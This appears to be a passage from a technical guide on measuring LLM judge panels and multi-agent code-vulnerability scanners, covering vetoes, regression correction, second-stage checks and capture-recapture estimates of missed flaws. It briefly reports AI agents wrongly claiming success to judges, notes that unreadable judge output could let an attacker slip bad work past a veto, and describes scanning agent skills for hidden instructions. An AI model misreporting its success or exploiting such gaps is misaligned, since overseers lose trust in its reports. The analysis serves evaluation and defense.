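*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. The models wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes, and then all 14 judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, marking 5,520 as valid and 453 as invalid.

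| | Invalid comments rejected | Valid comments approved |
|---|---|---|
| Typical single judge | under 25% | over 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.5% | 83.8% |
| Majority vote | 19.2% | not stated |
| Veto by 4 of 14 | 30.9% | 95.5% |

Most judges were therefore highly accurate overall while missing most of the bad comments. Approving everything would have been right 92% of the time.

In a *minority veto*, the panel rejects an item when a small, fixed number of judges object. A veto requiring four objections caught more invalid comments than a majority vote, but far fewer than the 48% in the example with independent judges. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so even a veto by a single judge would have missed them.

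The veto also rejected 4.5% of the valid comments. The published rates imply that it rejected about 140 invalid comments and 248 valid ones in the labelled set, so nearly two thirds of its rejections were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have rejected about 102 more invalid comments and 646 more valid ones. Gemini alone is therefore the better choice for a team that considers a miss worse than about six false alarms.

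Jain and colleagues instead wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, and they measured each method by its largest error across the labelled models. The veto's largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

The veto can estimate this share well while missing 69% of the invalid comments because its errors nearly cancel out. It approved about 313 invalid comments and rejected about 248 valid ones, a difference of only 1% of all comments. The errors would no longer cancel if the share of invalid comments were different. If 30% were invalid, a veto with the same error rates would reject only about 12% of all comments.

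A team also needs labelled data to find the best number of objections. Jain and colleagues chose four because it gave the lowest error on their labelled comments, so a team with different judges or a different task would have to repeat the test.

### Correcting the estimate by regression

A team that only needs to know how much of the work is good can leave the votes as they are and correct the total. Jain and colleagues did this with a regression based on one equation for each pair of writer and judge:

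share approved = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

Here *g* is the share of the writer's comments that are valid, *a* is the share of valid comments that the judge approves, and *b* is the share of invalid comments that the judge approves. 14 writers and 14 judges give 196 measured approval shares and 42 unknowns, with one *g* for each writer and one *a* and one *b* for each judge.

Approval shares alone are not enough to determine how many comments are valid. If a judge approves 94% of a model's comments, 94% may be valid and the judge perfect, or 90% may be valid and the judge lenient. The regression therefore finds values that fit the approval shares and stay close to those measured on labelled comments. It gives the most weight to matching each judge's measured ability to reject invalid comments.

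Without any labelled data, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one writer's comments reduced it to about the level of the best voting rule, and labels for five writers' comments reduced it to 1.2 points.

The comparison with voting is somewhat uneven. The veto's 2.8 points was the largest of six errors, whereas the regression's "largest" error was an average of six. Fitting the regression on five of the six labelled writers left only one for testing, so each of the six possible choices produced a single error. However, in the paper's appendix, with four or more labelled writers, even the worst choice of writers gave a smaller error than the best voting rule, so the regression probably has a real advantage.

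The regression cannot identify which comments are bad. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer.

### Close votes on correct code

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. Seven models, from GPT-4o mini to Kimi K2.6, judged 3,241 solutions that seven other models had written for programming problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, and 80.4% did.

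The panel split 4–3 on 16% of the solutions. On these close votes, it rejected 33.7% of the correct code, compared with 7.5% on the other votes, and approved 53.6% of the wrong code, compared with 39.1%.

Some increase is unavoidable on close votes. If seven independent judges each reject correct code with probability *f*, a particular set of four rejections and three approvals has probability *f*⁴(1 − *f*)³, and a particular set of three rejections and four approvals has probability *f*³(1 − *f*)⁴. There are 35 sets of each kind, so among correct solutions with a 4–3 split, the panel rejects a fraction *f*, the same as a single judge would.

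The published accuracies and rejection rates make it possible to calculate how each judge treated correct and wrong code.

| | Wrong code rejected | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 Turbo | 44% | 2% |
| Average of the seven judges | 60% | 23% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 78% | 46% |
| Panel (majority vote) | 58% | 12% |

The average judge rejected 23% of correct code. If every judge had that same error rate and erred independently, the panel would have rejected about 23% of correct code on close votes. The observed 33.7% is higher, but much of the increase from 7.5% would have occurred even with such judges.

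The panel as a whole was also not especially strict. It approved about 42% of the wrong code (misses) and rejected about 12% of the correct code (false alarms). Compared with the average judge, majority voting produced about half as many false alarms and nearly the same number of misses. False alarms still outnumbered misses on close votes, by about 140 to 60, mainly because most of the code was correct.

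Shu attributes part of the pattern to the panel's make-up. The strict judges were generally worse at telling correct code from wrong code, and they outnumbered the lenient, accurate ones, so they often decided close votes. Two other explanations failed because wrong rejections contained no more hedging than wrong approvals and were just as likely to cite a specific claim about the code. Because there were only seven judges, Shu does not claim to have isolated a cause.

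Shu's main experiment replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Replacing one vote can change a seven-judge decision only if the split is 4–3, so the tests were needed for only 16% of the solutions. Overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6% when the test result replaced a vote on the majority side. But the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and GLM-5 Turbo alone 87.2%, so accuracy alone did not justify keeping the panel.

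That ranking weights the two errors equally. The original panel rejected about 91 more wrong solutions than GLM-5 Turbo did, and 245 more correct ones. The panel would be the better choice for a team that considers one miss worse than about 2.7 false alarms.

### Newer judges lean both ways

Judges from 2026 make fewer errors, but many still approve or reject too readily, depending on the task. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 27 models judged 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agents' written accounts than on the screenshots, so they often approved agents that wrongly reported success. A majority vote of three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the three erred on the same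 recordings.

In hardware design, by contrast, most errors were false rejections. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2% of the correct modules, while GPT-4.1 rejected 59%.

Voting over five runs of the same model did not help, because 93–94% of the modules got the same verdict every time. When Mahmud changed the prompt to ask for the reasoning before the verdict instead of after it, and to have the models trace the circuit's logic step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. The new order alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average in the three models that benefited most. The tracing instruction alone did not help, because the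 models still gave their verdict first.

A judge can also seem strict because the labels are wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that five models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*.

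| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, same programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, after checking disputed labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Many of the supposedly correct programs that the newer models rejected had real defects. Farrag looked for defects mainly in rejected programs, so the figures in the last row may be slightly too low. Still, the original labels clearly made these models look much stricter than they were.

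### Measure the leaning and correct it

A team should start with labelled examples of both good and bad work, and have a person check the labels of items labelled good that the judges reject. It can then measure each judge's recall and false-alarm rate, and the panel's rates for each possible number of objections needed to reject an item. The overall rejection rate is not enough, because it can be correct even when the panel rejects good items and approves bad ones.

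If the judges give their verdict before their reasoning, the team should have them reason step by step first, then measure again before changing the voting rule. Removing a judge that rejects a lot of good work without catching much more bad work may also help.

The team can then require fewer objections for a rejection if the panel is too lenient, or more if it is too strict. The team can also limit the share of good work rejected, as Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) did for mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. On one set of competition problems, a panel made up of repeated votes by the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 46% of invalid solutions with a limit of 10%, and 38% with a limit of 5%. Every useful threshold rejected some valid solutions. Extra votes soon stopped improving these results, because changing the threshold only trades one error for the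 other.

If the team needs only the share of bad work, it can correct the panel's rejection rate directly:

share of bad work = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula in terms of good work, along with a confidence interval. If a panel with the veto's recall of 30.9% and false-alarm rate of 4.5% rejects 10% of a new batch, the estimated share of bad work is 0.055 / 0.264, or about 21%. If the false-alarm rate were actually 5.5%, the estimate would be about 18%.

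As a panel gets closer to the chance line, the denominator shrinks and such measurement errors matter more. When most work is good, the false-alarm rate usually contributes most of the uncertainty, so a team that wants a precise estimate should label more good examples than bad ones. To choose a threshold, the team also needs enough bad examples to measure recall.

Error rates measured on one source of work may not apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. The gap between its recall and false-alarm rate was 38 points for one model's answers and 9 points for another's. In one case, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. A team that measures its panel's error rates on code written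 by people should therefore measure them again before using the panel on code written by an AI agent.

### Decide how a missing verdict counts

Judges sometimes refuse to answer or return output that a program cannot read. In *Beyond Consensus*, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing at first, often because a judge had misquoted the comment or invented a label such as "partially valid".

The effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose 7 of 14 judges approve an item, 3 object and 4 give no readable verdict.

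| Rule | Decision | How missing verdicts count |
|---|---|---|
| Approve with at least 8 approvals | rejected | as objections |
| Approve with at least 11 approvals | rejected | as objections |
| Reject with at least 4 objections | approved | as approvals |
| Follow the majority of readable verdicts | approved | not at all |

With 14 readable verdicts, requiring 11 approvals is the same as letting four rejections veto a comment, but the two rules can give opposite results when verdicts are missing. Jain and colleagues required eight approvals for their majority vote, so it rejected many valid comments because verdicts were missing. After they matched misquoted comments and standardised the labels, only 3.5% of verdicts were missing, and the majority vote's largest error fell from 14.8 to 4.8 points. These changes had little effect on the veto.

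The veto is not necessarily safer, because it counts a missing or unreadable answer as approval. An attacker who could make the judges' answers unreadable might get bad work through.

Leaving out items with missing verdicts can make a panel look better than it is. In a related experiment, *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) dropped a solution if any of the seven judges gave an unreadable answer after seeing the others' verdicts. Of the 277 solutions dropped in the first round, 31.1% had originally split the panel 4–3, compared with 3.7% of those kept. The panel's original votes were right on 70.8% of the dropped solutions and 92.0% of the rest.

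A team should decide how to handle missing verdicts before it sees the results. It could ask a judge again after an unreadable answer, then send the item to a person if the verdicts still missing could change the decision. In its tests, it should keep every item in the total and calculate the error rates twice, counting missing verdicts first as approvals and then as rejections. If the two results differ substantially, the team needs to resolve the missing verdicts before it can trust the panel's measured tendency to approve or reject.

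## Flag widely first, then check each flag

Union voting misses the fewest threats but raises the most false alarms. A second stage that tries to confirm or refute each flag can greatly reduce the false alarms while keeping most of the recall. Pinzger and colleagues tested such a system on PrimeVul.

### How the error rates combine

The second stage, or *check*, examines only the items that the first stage flags. If the two stages err independently among threats and among harmless items, their rates multiply:

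recall = first-stage recall × share of real threats that the check keeps

false-alarm rate = first-stage false-alarm rate × share of false alarms that the check keeps

In the voting example, the union of five agents had a recall of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.41. A check that keeps 90% of real flaws and 10% of false alarms would lower recall to 0.89 and the false-alarm rate to 0.04. The table shows the effect of the same check at two vote thresholds, for 1,000 functions of which 10 are vulnerable.

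| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flaws found | False alarms | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union (1 of 5) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 9.9 | 405 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 9.1 | 81 | 0 |
| Union, then check | 0.89 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 41 | 415 |
| 2 of 5, then check | 0.82 | 0.01 | 8.2 | 8 | 90 |

The check makes a wide first stage easier to justify. Without it, lowering the threshold from two votes to one adds about 423 false alarms per extra flaw found. The check lets through only a tenth of the extra false alarms but nine tenths of the extra flaws, which reduces that figure to 47. The team has to run about 470 more checks per extra flaw.

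The check can only remove flags, so the first stage's recall is an upper limit for the whole system.

### When the check shares the first stage's blind spot

The two stages' rates can't simply be multiplied if the check tends to make the same mistakes as the first stage. Suppose the check, run on all 1,000 functions, would confirm 9 of the 10 vulnerable ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. If those 99 are all among the 405 that the first stage wrongly flags, the final false-alarm rate is 0.10 instead of 0.04. If the check also rejects the flaws that the first stage is most likely to miss, the final recall is 0.90. The check alone would have produced the same two rates, so the first stage adds nothing. Requiring two of the five votes would have given higher recall and fewer false alarms.

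In the worst case, the check confirms every flag. This could happen with the database flaw that every run wrongly reported in Snyk's benchmark. The same model would probably repeat the mistake if it reread the code, but running the function would show that it never contacts a database.

A check that removes the same share of real flaws as of false alarms shortens the list without improving it.

A team should therefore test the checking step on flags from its own first stage, not on randomly chosen code, and measure what share of the correct flags and what share of the false alarms the step keeps.

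### Argument between roles

One way to check a flag is to have another agent argue against it. The courtroom-like system in *Let the Trial Begin*, called VulTrial, does this in four steps:

1. A security researcher lists possible flaws, with a reason and an impact for each.
2. The code's author refutes each claim, or accepts it and proposes a fix.
3. A moderator summarises both sides.
4. A review board rules on each claim and rates its severity.

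The system flags the function only if the board finds at least one valid, severe flaw that needs an immediate fix. The table shows results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, with rates calculated from the published pair outcomes.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 19.1% | 16.6% | +2.5 |
| Mock court | 59.8% | 52.6% | +7.1 |
| Mock court, moderator fine-tuned | 57.5% | 47.1% | +10.4 |
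| The same, without the code's author | 78.2% | 73.6% | +4.6 |
| The same, with three rounds of debate | 63.2% | 56.1% | +7.1 |

The court flagged about three times as much code as the single agent, so it did not reduce false alarms overall. Comparing the court with and without the code's author shows the effect of the argument itself more clearly. Adding the author lowered the false-alarm rate by 26 points and recall by 21. This is slightly better than removing flags at random, but each difference in the last column has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

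More debate did not help. Over three rounds, the code-author agent went from accepting 1.7 claims for every one it refuted to accepting 3, and the system flagged more code, both vulnerable and safe.

Fine-tuning the author agent on 50 pairs had the opposite effect. It then refuted about four claims for each one it accepted, and recall fell to 20.9% and the false-alarm rate to 15.9%. How readily the author agent accepted claims therefore largely determined how much the system flagged. All four agents read the same function, so their argument gave them no new evidence about it.

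### Testing a stated hypothesis

*VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each flag by looking for specific evidence in the rest of the program. Several specialised agents first mark risky operations, and the system merges their reports by flaw type and line. It then turns each report into a hypothesis that states the conditions an attack requires and the path by which an attacker's input would reach the risky operation.

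One agent tests the conditions and discards the hypothesis if the program rules out a necessary one. Suppose the hypothesis requires a function to copy text that is too long into a buffer. The hypothesis fails if an earlier function rejects text longer than 256 characters. A final validator then looks for safeguards along the path, such as a bounds check or an early return.

With GPT-4o on PrimeVul, this system judged both versions correctly in 26.6% of pairs, compared with 18.6% for the mock court. It had a lower false-alarm rate (36.7% versus 52.6%) and lower recall (about 53% versus 60%), but its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by about 17 points, compared with 7 for the mock court.

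Much of this gain probably came from the extra code the agents could read. The figures for the mock court match those in its original paper, where the agents saw only the function. When Wang and colleagues withheld the surrounding code from their own system, it got 17.5% of pairs right. The full system got 28.7% right on the 304 pairs that came with context, and they appear to have used the same pairs for this test.

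They also ran the system without its final validator, which shows how much that one step removes:

| | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul, without final validator | 68.6% | 65.0% |
| PrimeVul, full system | about 53% | 36.7% |
| SVEN, without final validator | about 77% | 72.3% |
| SVEN, full system | about 76% | 55.4% |

On SVEN, a smaller dataset of hand-checked fixes, the validator barely lowered recall. However, the test set has only about 80 pairs, so this may be partly luck.

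In a separate test on SVEN, Wang and colleagues told each method which type of flaw to look for. A direct question had a recall of about 73% and a false-alarm rate of 49%, while the hypothesis check had about 43% and 20%. Each method's recall was about 23 to 24 points above what random flagging would achieve at the same false-alarm rate, so the check mainly made the system flag code less often. If 1% of samples were flawed, the check would avoid about 95 false alarms for each additional flaw it missed. The direct question is better for a team that considers one missed flaw worse than 95 false alarms.

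Wang and colleagues warn that the validator may reject real flaws when the code it retrieves is incomplete. For example, it might find a safeguard but miss a second route that bypasses the safeguard.

### Dismissing a flag only at high confidence

A check can also require stronger evidence to dismiss a flag than to confirm it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Agent Skills in the Wild* to examine 31,132 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give AI agents new abilities. Anyone can publish a skill, and an agent that loads one may run its code with access to the user's files.

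Two scanners selected the candidates. One searched for fixed patterns, such as code that reads passwords, and the other used small language-model classifiers to find hidden instructions and similar threats. If either scanner flagged a skill, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the whole skill. It needed a confidence of at least 0.8 to dismiss a finding from the pattern scanner, but only 0.6 to confirm one.

If the stated confidence were an accurate probability, the 0.8 rule would keep any flag with at least a 20% chance of being right. By the cost formula, this suits a team that considers one miss as bad as four false alarms.

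Taken literally, the rule gives odd results at intermediate confidence. A skill that the model calls harmless with 0.7 confidence stays flagged, but one it calls vulnerable with 0.5 confidence does not count as a finding.

To measure the errors, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, of which 63 were vulnerable. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Recall | Precision | Vulnerable skills found | False alarms |
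|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner alone | 91.2% | 71.4% | about 57 | about 23 |
| Both scanners, then the model | 82.5% | 86.7% | 52 | 8 |

The full system raised about 15 fewer false alarms but missed five or six more vulnerable skills, so it avoided about three false alarms for each extra miss. Liu and colleagues consider this a good trade where people can review the flagged skills. But a team with enough reviewers might prefer the longer list if it considers a miss worse than three false alarms. If only 1% of skills were vulnerable, the full system would avoid about 125 false alarms per extra miss, and the check would be much easier to justify.

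Liu and colleagues report that the 0.8 requirement reduced model-caused misses by 23%. The full system missed 11 vulnerable skills, so the requirement can have prevented at most about three misses.

A vote would not have worked with these two scanners because both flagged only 128 of the 12,847 candidates, about a quarter of the overlap expected by chance. Requiring agreement would have discarded the other 99% before anyone examined them.

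### How good these checks are

The table compares the checks on the same two measures. The share kept is the rate with the check divided by the rate without it.

| Check | Correct flags kept | False alarms kept |
|---|---|---|
| Argument by the code's author (PrimeVul) | 74% | 64% |
| Final validator (PrimeVul) | 78% | 56% |
| Final validator (SVEN) | 98% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (agent skills) | about 90% | about 35% |

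None of these checks removes close to 90% of false alarms, the share removed in the first example. With the rates from the last row, a check after the five-agent union would give a recall of 0.89 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14. Requiring two of the five votes would do better on both, with a recall of 0.91 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08, but only if the agents erred independently.

All of these results come from models released in 2024, and current models may be better at checking. The first three rows also come from patched functions, which are harder to dismiss than ordinary code.

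### Running the code to reproduce the flaw

Running the program provides evidence about a flagged flaw that does not depend on a second language model's opinion. If an agent can make the program crash or reveal a secret, the flaw is probably real. The flaw may still exist after a failed attempt, because the agent may have built the program incorrectly or tried the wrong input.

Suppose the agent can reproduce 60% of the real flaws that the five-agent union flags, and wrongly appears to reproduce 1% of the false alarms. In the 1,000 functions, it would confirm about 6 real flaws and 4 false alarms, so about 59% of its confirmed flags would be right. About 4 of the other 405 flags would also be real flaws, which is 1%, no higher than the rate in unscanned code. A team with few reviewers could reasonably check these flags last, but deleting them would lose 4 of the 10 flaws.

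Reproduction can also mislead. A test can crash harmless code by calling a function with input that the rest of the program never passes to it. And a crash may be an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability, like most of the findings that OSS-Scanner sent to curl.

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* (October 2025) describes an agent that lists possible flaws in a program, then tries to trigger each one in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where an attack can do no damage. The agent found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test programs. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for that test, so we can't tell how far above the chance line the agent was.

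The company renamed the tool Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* states that false-positive rates fell by more than 50% during the trial, and that noise fell by 84% in one case. It does not give the starting rates, so a halving could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%, which would leave reviewers with very different amounts of work.

The same announcement reports 792 critical findings in more than 1.2 million code changes and presents this share, under 0.1%, as a sign of little noise. But a scanner that missed most critical flaws would also report few of them. The page gives neither the tool's recall nor the share of these findings that were real.

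According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, the tool marks a finding as validated if it can reproduce the issue. Otherwise the finding stays unvalidated, and engineers can read the logs and try again. This avoids treating a failed attempt as proof that the code is safe.

Outside researchers could measure the missing error rates, but they need access to the scanner. Constantin reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had published the command-line tool's source code but restricted access to the scanner (*OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

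### How Cursor and Anthropic check their findings

Bugbot, from the code-editor company Cursor, reviews proposed code changes for security flaws and other bugs. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan) explains that the version released in July 2025 read each change eight times, with the parts of the change in a different random order each time. It grouped similar reports, dropped those that came from only one pass, and had another model look for false alarms among the rest. Kaplan calls the filtering of single-pass reports majority voting, but as described, a report needed only two of the eight passes to be kept for the final check.

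In autumn 2025, Cursor replaced the fixed passes with a single agent that decides where to look. The old version had needed instructions to hold back, but the new one was too cautious, so Cursor told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and flag when in doubt. Kaplan credits this redesign with the largest improvement but does not say whether Cursor kept the separate validator model.

Cursor measures progress by the *resolution rate*, the share of reported bugs that developers have fixed by the time they accept the change, as judged by a language model. By January 2026, the rate had risen from 52% to over 70%, and the average number of reports per review from 0.4 to 0.7. Reports that developers did not act on therefore stayed at about 0.2 per review, while those they acted on more than doubled.

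A later post, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao), gives a resolution rate of 78% and treats the remaining bug reports as false positives. The resolution rate only approximates precision, since developers may ignore a real bug or change harmless code because Bugbot flagged it. It also doesn't measure missed bugs. Zhao compares Bugbot with five rival products, whose rates range from 31% to 63%, but the products reviewed different code changes, and one that reported only obvious bugs could have the highest rate.

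Cursor has not yet relied on running the code. Kaplan's *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix* lists letting Bugbot verify its own findings as future work.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a review service for its coding tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents read a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step then checks their findings against how the code behaves. Voting would help little here, because agents with different tasks will rarely report the same bug.

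Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true share could be higher, because an engineer may ignore a bad finding without marking it. The announcement does not report recall, the share of bugs that the reviewers found. The share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure recall.

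Anthropic's page for its vulnerability product, *Claude Security*, says that Claude re-examines each result to prove or disprove it, then rates the result's severity and its own confidence in it. *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) adds that the check examines each finding independently and reduces false positives. Neither page reports recall, precision or a false-alarm rate.

### What checking costs

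Each check adds model calls. Running a single GPT-4o agent on PrimeVul's 870 test functions cost $8.10, while running the mock court cost about $32. The hypothesis system produced about 7,000 output tokens (pieces of words) per function, 2.3 times as many as the mock court.

Deployed tools can cost much more because they read more code. Anthropic's review service takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 per change on average, so a company with 50 changes a day would pay $750–1,250 a day. OpenAI warns that a first scan with Codex Security can take several hours, or several days for a large program.

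Whether a check is worth its price depends mainly on how many of the flags are wrong. A check saves money if:

(share of flags that are false × share of false alarms removed × C_FA) − (share of flags that are real × share of real flaws removed × C_miss) > cost of one check

About 97.6% of the flags from the five-agent union are false, so the check in the first example saves an average of 0.88 human reviews per flag. It also discards a real flaw for about 0.24% of flags. If a miss is as bad as 45 false alarms, that loss is equivalent to 0.11 reviews per flag, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.77 times the effort of a human review.

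If a missed detection is worse than about 369 false alarms, using the check to delete flags does more harm than good, even if the check is free. A team in that position can still use the check to decide which flags people should read first.

### When a vote is enough

A vote needs no further model calls once the agents have given their verdicts. A vote can be enough if several agents look for the same flaws, most of them find the real ones, and their false alarms differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to meeting these conditions on Snyk's small programs.

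A vote may also be the only option when there is too little time to check each flag or nothing to run as a test. A chatbot that screens messages for attacks cannot keep the user waiting for 20 minutes, and a phishing message usually contains no program.

A separate check is more useful than a vote when the vote would discard real flaws. For example, most of o3's runs missed the ksmbd flaw, but reproducing it once could have confirmed it. A check is also better when the agents repeat the same false alarm, if it uses evidence they did not have, such as the calling functions or the result of running the code.

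The two methods also work together, as in the first version of Bugbot. In the example of 1,000 functions, requiring two votes before the check reduces the number of checks from 415 to 90 and the false alarms from 41 to 8, but misses about 0.7 more of the 10 flaws. By these figures, checking every flag is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about 47 false alarms plus the work of 470 checks.

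## Estimate what the ensemble missed and report both error rates

On a labelled test set, a team can count every error. In everyday use, the team examines only the items that the ensemble flags. It can calculate the ensemble's precision from how many flags are right, but it can't calculate recall without knowing how many threats are among the unflagged items.

For example, agents A and B examine 1,000 functions and together flag 100. Reviewers check all 100 and confirm that 36 are vulnerable, so precision is 36%. If few of the other 900 functions are vulnerable, the 64 wrong flags give a false-alarm rate of about 7%. Recall depends on how many of the 900 are vulnerable.

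A test set can have the same gap if its labels come from flagged items. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of decisions about which papers to include in a literature review. The researchers could confirm a paper as eligible only if at least one of four original methods had proposed it, so their 316 eligible papers can't include any that all nine missed.

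Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, work out what different kinds of evidence can reveal about recall, even with unlimited data.

### Agreement and confirmed flags

Agreement between agents does not show that they are right. Chang and Zhang consider agents that all use the same internal representation of the items. Suppose a group of functions looks identical to every agent, and 30% of them are vulnerable. The agents can't tell which ones, so any voting rule will get at least 30% of the group wrong on average, however many agents vote. If 90% were vulnerable instead, the agents would return the same verdicts and agree just as often. Methods that estimate error rates without labels, such as Dawid–Skene, have to assume that what the verdicts have in common is the truth, and we cannot test that assumption from the verdicts alone.

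Confirmed flags are better evidence, but they set only a lower limit on recall. In the example, all 900 unflagged functions could be vulnerable, which would make recall 36/936, or about 4%. If none were, recall would be 100%.

### What the overlap between agents shows

Records of which agent found each flaw can lower the upper limit. Of the 36 confirmed flaws, A alone found 12, B alone found 8, and both found 16. A therefore found 16 of B's 24 flaws, or two thirds. If A was equally good at finding the flaws that B missed, its other 12 finds are two thirds of those. B then missed 18 flaws, and A missed 6 of them too. In general:

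flaws missed by both = found by A alone × found by B alone / found by both

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, the simplest form of a method called *capture–recapture*. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen developed it in 1896 to count migrating fish, and Lincoln developed it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl.

Agents' errors are usually correlated, so A probably finds a smaller share of the flaws that B missed than of those B found, and the two agents together probably miss more than 6. Chang and Zhang prove that the formula gives a minimum for the number of missed flaws as long as A is at least as likely to find a flaw that B found as one that B missed. Recall is then at most 36/42, or about 86%. With counts this small, the estimate of 6 has a standard error of about 4, so the 86% limit is also uncertain.

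Actual recall can be far below the limit. In the earlier example, a model always finds the same half of the flaws and finds each of the others in one run out of five. If two runs examine code with 100 flaws, on average both find 52, each finds another 8 that the other misses, and both miss 32. The formula gives a minimum of 8 × 8 / 52, or about 1.2 missed flaws, so the limit on recall is 98%, but actual recall is 68%.

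Earlier research on people inspecting software found errors in the same direction. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, concluded that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no capture-recapture model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

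In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers nominated 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accepted 120 of the 200. Recall is at least 120/920, or 13%, which assumes that all 800 other papers were acceptable. Each reviewer alone nominated 30 of the accepted papers, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first two each found 30 alone and 6 together. All three therefore missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, so recall is at most 120/270, or 44%.

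A team with several agents can also compare one agent with a group. Comparing the first reviewer with the other two combined gives a minimum of only 30 × 66 / 24, or about 83 missed papers. The team can use the largest of these minimums if the assumption about correlation holds for the comparison that produced it.

#### Seven models on the Windows kernel

Little overlap between agents' findings usually means that they missed many flaws, and a large security test is consistent with this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven models search twelve parts of the Windows kernel for flaws and prove each one with a program that crashed the system. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still caused a crash in a version of Windows released nine months later. Only 16 of these were found by more than one model.

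Ten further runs of the strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, with various analysis tools found another 76 such flaws. The seven models had therefore found at most 70 of 146, or 48%. Microsoft's fixes give a second check. Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities during the nine months, but only 58 of those fixes blocked any of the models' crash programs, which implies a recall of about 25% on those flaws.

A team can make a similar check by keeping its scan results and comparing them with vulnerabilities that others report later. The team learns little this way about flaws that everyone else has missed too.

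### Estimate specialists' misses separately for each kind of flaw

Agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw can violate the assumption about correlation, because one specialist will probably miss the flaws that another finds. In this example, a program has 40 injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands, and 40 memory flaws. Agent A finds 30 injection flaws and 4 memory flaws, and agent B finds 4 injection flaws and 30 memory flaws.

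| | Injection flaws | Memory flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A alone | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Found by B alone | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Found by both | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Actually missed by both | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Minimum missed, by the formula | 9 | 9 | 131 |

The formula gives a minimum of 131 missed flaws when applied to all flaws together, but the agents missed only 18. It gives the right answer when applied to each kind of flaw separately, because the agents are independent within each kind. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the limit only within a specialism where the assumption holds.

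Smaller groups make the estimate less stable. If B had missed one of the three injection flaws that both agents found, the minimum would rise from 9 to 28 × 1 / 2 = 14. If each specialist reports only its own kind of flaw, no findings overlap, and the team would need a second agent for each kind to use the formula.

Separate estimates for each kind of flaw can also help with general-purpose agents, because pooling an easy kind with a difficult one makes the agents look more thorough than they are. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, all five Claude configurations found every command-injection flaw on Snyk's list but only about half of the path-traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

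### Keep the records that the estimate needs

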